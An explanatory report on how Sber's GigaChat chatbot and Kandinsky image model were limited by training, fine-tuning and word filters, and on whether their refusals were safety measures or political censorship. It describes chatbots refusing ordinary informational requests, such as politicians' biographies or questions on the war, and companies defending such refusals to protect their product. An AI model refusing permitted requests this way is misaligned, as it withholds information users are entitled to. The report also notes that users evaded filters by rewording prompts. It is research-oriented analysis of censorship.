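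Joining AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code* (English text, 2023) is voluntary, and the code covers only civilian systems. It calls human rights and freedoms the greatest value in developing AI. It prohibits systems that can purposefully harm people's lives, health or property, and it encourages developers to tell users about a system's limitations. Its request that developers look for discrimination, including on grounds of political views, applies to systems that sort people into groups. The code has no clause on freedom of speech.

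The code requires developers to comply with national law. Since March 2022, Russian law has punished spreading what the state considers false information about the armed forces, so a company could follow the code by making its chatbot refuse to discuss the war. Sber and its critics could both be right about why GigaChat refused.

The code is also a weak check on its signatories. It provides for a commission to consider applications to join, but sets no penalties for breaking the rules. AI Alliance Russia's published list of commission members begins with Andrey Neznamov, a managing director of Sberbank. In TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*, Ludmila Bogatyreva of the agency Polylog complained that vague phrases, such as human supervision where "reasonably applicable", made the rules hard to understand.

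### How developers build in limits

Developers can limit a chatbot at three stages. One is the training data, where they can remove texts so that the model never learns about a subject or learns only one side of it. A model can also learn a one-sided view without anyone intending it. Fortune (2026) describes research in *Nature* that found Chinese state-controlled media had entered AI training data and could influence models' answers about China.

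During fine-tuning, developers can show the model examples of refusals, or reward it for answers that human raters consider safe. The model then tends to refuse similar requests, but a user may still get an answer by rewording the question.

Finally, developers can add a separate filter, which may be a list of forbidden phrases or a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden). The filter checks the request before the chatbot answers, or the reply before the user sees it. If it finds a problem, it substitutes a prewritten message, even though the chatbot itself may be able to answer.

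T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* reports that all three methods are used in Russia. Filters have a practical advantage there because the list of prohibitions changes quickly and filters are cheap to update, whereas retraining a model to forget a single bestselling book would be prohibitively expensive.

*GigaChat Family*, Sber's paper on later versions of the model, says that professional "AI trainers" judged the answers used in fine-tuning on safety as well as accuracy and obedience to instructions. Its ethical statement mentions a "censorship filter" for "inappropriate content" in the service's programming interface (API), but does not list the topics the filter covers. The statement also names censorship as a misuse to which the research should not contribute.

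GigaChain's *GigaChat Python SDK* also lists a setting for programmers called "profanity_check", a name that suggests a filter for swearing. But at least one published program that calls GigaChat also checks for replies that end with the label "blacklist", which could cover any subject.

There is no comparable evidence that Sber removed political material from the training data. The known cleaning steps for ruGPT-3.5 dealt with duplicates and badly formed text, regardless of subject. The choice of books, articles and social media posts could still have biased the model, even if nobody intended it.

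Some of Sber's later safety work seems to have had an ordinary ethical purpose. One part of the MERA suite tests whether a model can recognise the harmless answer to a question. *GigaChat Family* reports scores of 48.3% for ruGPT-3.5, 86.2% for GPT-4o and 94.8% for GigaChat 2 MAX, which equals the human score. The test does not measure which topics a chatbot refuses to discuss.

### The complaint about Kandinsky

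The first public row was about pictures. On 26 April 2023, two days after GigaChat's launch, Sergei Mironov said he had filed a complaint about Kandinsky 2.1, the model GigaChat used to generate images. Mironov led the party A Just Russia – For Truth in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. Reuters' *Zombie alert* (2023) reported his objection that Kandinsky consistently produced negative images of Russia. The complaint did not concern GigaChat's written answers, and visitors to Sber's website could use Kandinsky directly, without an invitation to GigaChat.

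Mironov wanted the Prosecutor-General to investigate Kandinsky for "Russophobia", according to The Insider, an independent Russian investigative outlet. He said the model never got the colours of the Russian flag right, although it drew the Ukrainian and American flags correctly. The prompt "I love Donbas" produced Ukrainian colours, and "I am a Z-patriot", a phrase associated with support for the invasion, produced something like a zombie. Mironov suggested that the developers had used technology from "unfriendly states", and he worried about the effect on schoolchildren.

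The Insider had a more mundane explanation for the flags, which was that image models often got them wrong. Kandinsky also gave Italy's flag horizontal stripes and coloured the French flag like Ukraine's.

On 26 April, Sber's developers changed what Kandinsky would draw, though they did not fix how it drew the Russian flag. Kandinsky had previously filtered out pornography and violence but would draw Putin naked, and users often asked it to for fun. That day, the request "naked Putin" began to return a Russian flag with the colours in the right order. About 20 minutes later, it began to return meadows of flowers instead.

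Kandinsky still drew other people naked, including Mironov himself and the former Olympic gymnast Alina Kabaeva. It also drew former president Dmitry Medvedev naked at first, but the prompt "Dmitry Medvedev naked on horseback" soon returned flowers too. Users could get round the block on Putin with prompts that left out the word "naked", such as "Putin in yellow underwear".

The block protected the president but not Kabaeva, so safety does not explain it. A sensible safety rule would have covered naked pictures of any real person. Nobody could have retrained the model in 20 minutes, so the speed of the changes suggests a filter on particular words. The timing suggests that Sber was reacting to Mironov's complaint, but there is no evidence that an official asked for the block. Companies outside Russia showed similar commercial caution. The American image service Midjourney banned users for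 requesting pictures of Xi Jinping, and its head, David Holz, had cited the risk to its availability in China.

### What GigaChat itself refused in 2023

Records of GigaChat's refusals from 2023 are scarce. There seems to be no published set of its answers from that year on the war, Crimea or Putin.

The clearest documented refusal comes from Nikita Maltsev's tests, in which GigaChat wrote the Aeroflot news item only after he had replaced Zhirinovsky and Derzhavin with invented people. Zhirinovsky, a nationalist, had died the year before, and Derzhavin had died in 1816. Zhirinovsky's name might have triggered a political filter, but a rule against inventing news about real people, which many people would consider ethical, would have had the same result. Maltsev changed both names at once, so his test cannot show which explanation is correct.

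The Bell, an independent Russian business publication, makes a much broader claim in *How Russia is losing the AI race*. It says that Russian chatbots cannot discuss the war, LGBT rights or criticism of Putin, and that Sber's "special censorship model" is so strict that GigaChat is "simply unusable". Sber itself mentioned a censorship filter, which supports the claim that GigaChat has a censorship model. "Unusable" seems exaggerated for the whole product, since GigaChat completed several of Maltsev's tasks, if not very well. It is also unclear whether The Bell's description fits the first version.

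Sber was sometimes less strict than its competitors. In *Why Putin's Faith in Russia's 'Homegrown Midjourney' Is Misplaced*, Dubow (2023) tested several image tools with Russian requests, repeating each five times. ChatGPT and Yandex's Shedevrum refused to draw the "special military operation", the Kremlin's name for the war in Ukraine, while Sber's Kandinsky drew a generic modern soldier.

### Pressure for patriotic answers

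On 24 November 2023, Putin spoke at AI Journey, the conference where Sber had announced its new GigaChat model a day earlier. Gref was beside him, according to Aaj News' *Putin says West cannot have AI monopoly*. According to The Moscow Times (2023), Putin said that Western search engines and generative models often worked "in a very selective, biased way" and sometimes ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture. He complained that many systems were "trained on Western data for the Western market". Meduza's *Cancellation in the digital space* (2023) reported that he called for Russian models that drew on traditional values, the languages of Russia's peoples and world culture.

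To meet that demand, developers would have to change the training data or the fine-tuning. A filter can block answers the authorities dislike, but it cannot change the account of history a model has learned.

Dubow's tests offer some support for Putin's complaint about bias. ChatGPT depicted Euromaidan, the protests in Kyiv that began in 2013, as a large, peaceful and hopeful gathering. When Dubow asked for the Russian view, ChatGPT refused, citing neutrality. But the Russian tools were only slightly more likely to reflect Russian interpretations than Western ones, which Dubow attributed to the many English-language images in their training data.

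By May 2024, officials were criticising Russian chatbots for saying too little. Valery Fadeyev, head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, asked why Yandex's and VK's assistants would not answer questions about the status of Donetsk and Luhansk or the killings of civilians in Bucha. He said ChatGPT at least gave both sides. Igor Ashmanov, a member of the same council, also disliked giving both sides and said a child "should have one answer". Medvedev called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward". The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* reports these complaints but does not mention GigaChat.

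Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, replied that avoiding the answer was the best the company could do for now, because after a bad answer "we would have most likely been banned altogether". Sber operated under the same laws and had the state as its majority owner, so it probably had similar reasons for caution. On this account, a company may block political questions to protect its product, even without an ideological aim or a specific order.

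### Tests of later versions

The largest study to include GigaChat, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), compared 14 models from Russia, China, the United States, France and Israel. It tested GigaChat Max Preview, a much newer model than the one Sber launched in 2023. The researchers, from Ghent University in Belgium, asked each model to "Tell me about" 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists and other political figures, in as many of the six official languages of the United Nations as it supported.

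This produced 156,486 replies, of which about 5,200 (3.3%) were refusals. GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian. Both refused most often when the person was born in Russia.

Noels and colleagues also looked at how the refusals were worded. If a model returned exactly the same text to many different questions, they called the refusal "canned" and took it as a sign of a separate filter. They attributed refusals with varied wording to fine-tuning. GigaChat gave canned refusals, which fits Sber's account of a filter in the API.

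A request for a short biography is rarely dangerous, so ordinary safety concerns do not easily explain these results. But the results are limited as evidence of censorship. The researchers could not establish intent, and they counted some replies as refusals because the model said it did not know the person. They also left out athletes, singers and other people outside politics, so they could not check whether GigaChat was just as reluctant to discuss well-known Russians in general. The domestic pattern was not unique to Russian companies either. With its default safety filters on, Google's Gemini refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

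A small, informal test of GigaChat 3 had a different result. The tester had Anthropic's chatbot Claude write 21 questions on subjects sensitive in Russia, such as who started the war in Ukraine, and then put them to the large preview model that Sber released in November 2025. The model refused to answer two questions in English and three in Russian. Claude also assessed the answers, and found a pro-Russian bias in three of the Russian ones and none of the English ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o also gave three biased answers in Russian. Alibaba's Qwen3, given an equivalent set of questions about China, showed a bias towards the Chinese Communist Party in 19 of 21 answers in each language.

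The model refused three of the 21 questions, or 14%, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 36%. The tester ran the downloaded weights instead of using Sber's service, so any filter that Sber kept on its own servers was absent. This may be why the model answered so freely, though it was also newer than the one in the Ghent study and faced different questions.

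By August 2025, GigaChat was part of Max, the messaging app that the government was promoting as a national standard. That month, the pro-war blogger Ivan Dymov asked GigaChat's public service for "objective, independent" media in Russian, and its list included outlets that the authorities had labelled "foreign agents" or banned as "undesirable". One of them was Meduza, which reported the story in *Commitment to providing facts without bias*. Konstantin Pridybaylo of the state broadcaster RT asked for bloggers to follow, and it named Alexei Navalny and other opponents of the war.

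Journalists at The Bell got similar recommendations. A day after publishing them, they reported that GigaChat had begun to suggest state-controlled agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti instead, and no longer described its choices as independent. The change was probably deliberate, because it was consistent and came so soon after the publicity, although chatbots can also vary their answers by chance. As with Kandinsky, it followed complaints from government supporters. This time the system gave a different answer instead of blocking the request, so a simple filter can't fully explain the change. Sber may have changed the chatbot's hidden instructions or the sources it searched.

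The episode is good evidence of political control over the 2025 service. But that control had gaps, since GigaChat had been recommending banned media inside the government's preferred app until someone noticed.

### Telling a safety filter from a political one

The best test would use pairs of requests that differ only in political sensitivity. For instance, a tester could ask for evidence of war crimes by Russian troops, then by another army. If the chatbot refused both requests, it might have a general rule about violence, but if it refused only the one about Russian troops, safety would be a poor explanation. The Insider tested Kandinsky this way by requesting the same kind of picture of different people.

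Comparisons with foreign models would also help. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused far more often, but the gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which makes a purely technical explanation less likely. The researchers caution that this does not prove regulation caused the refusals. Western models are not a neutral baseline. According to Fortune, Meta's Oversight Board found that American companies' models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech.

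Outsiders can also test a downloaded model and Sber's public service with the same questions. If only the service refuses, the cause is probably a filter or instructions Sber added. This comparison is possible for recent GigaChat models but not for the 2023 chatbot, because Sber never released its fine-tuned weights. For that version, the most useful evidence would be the filter's rules and the instructions Sber gave to the people who rated its answers.
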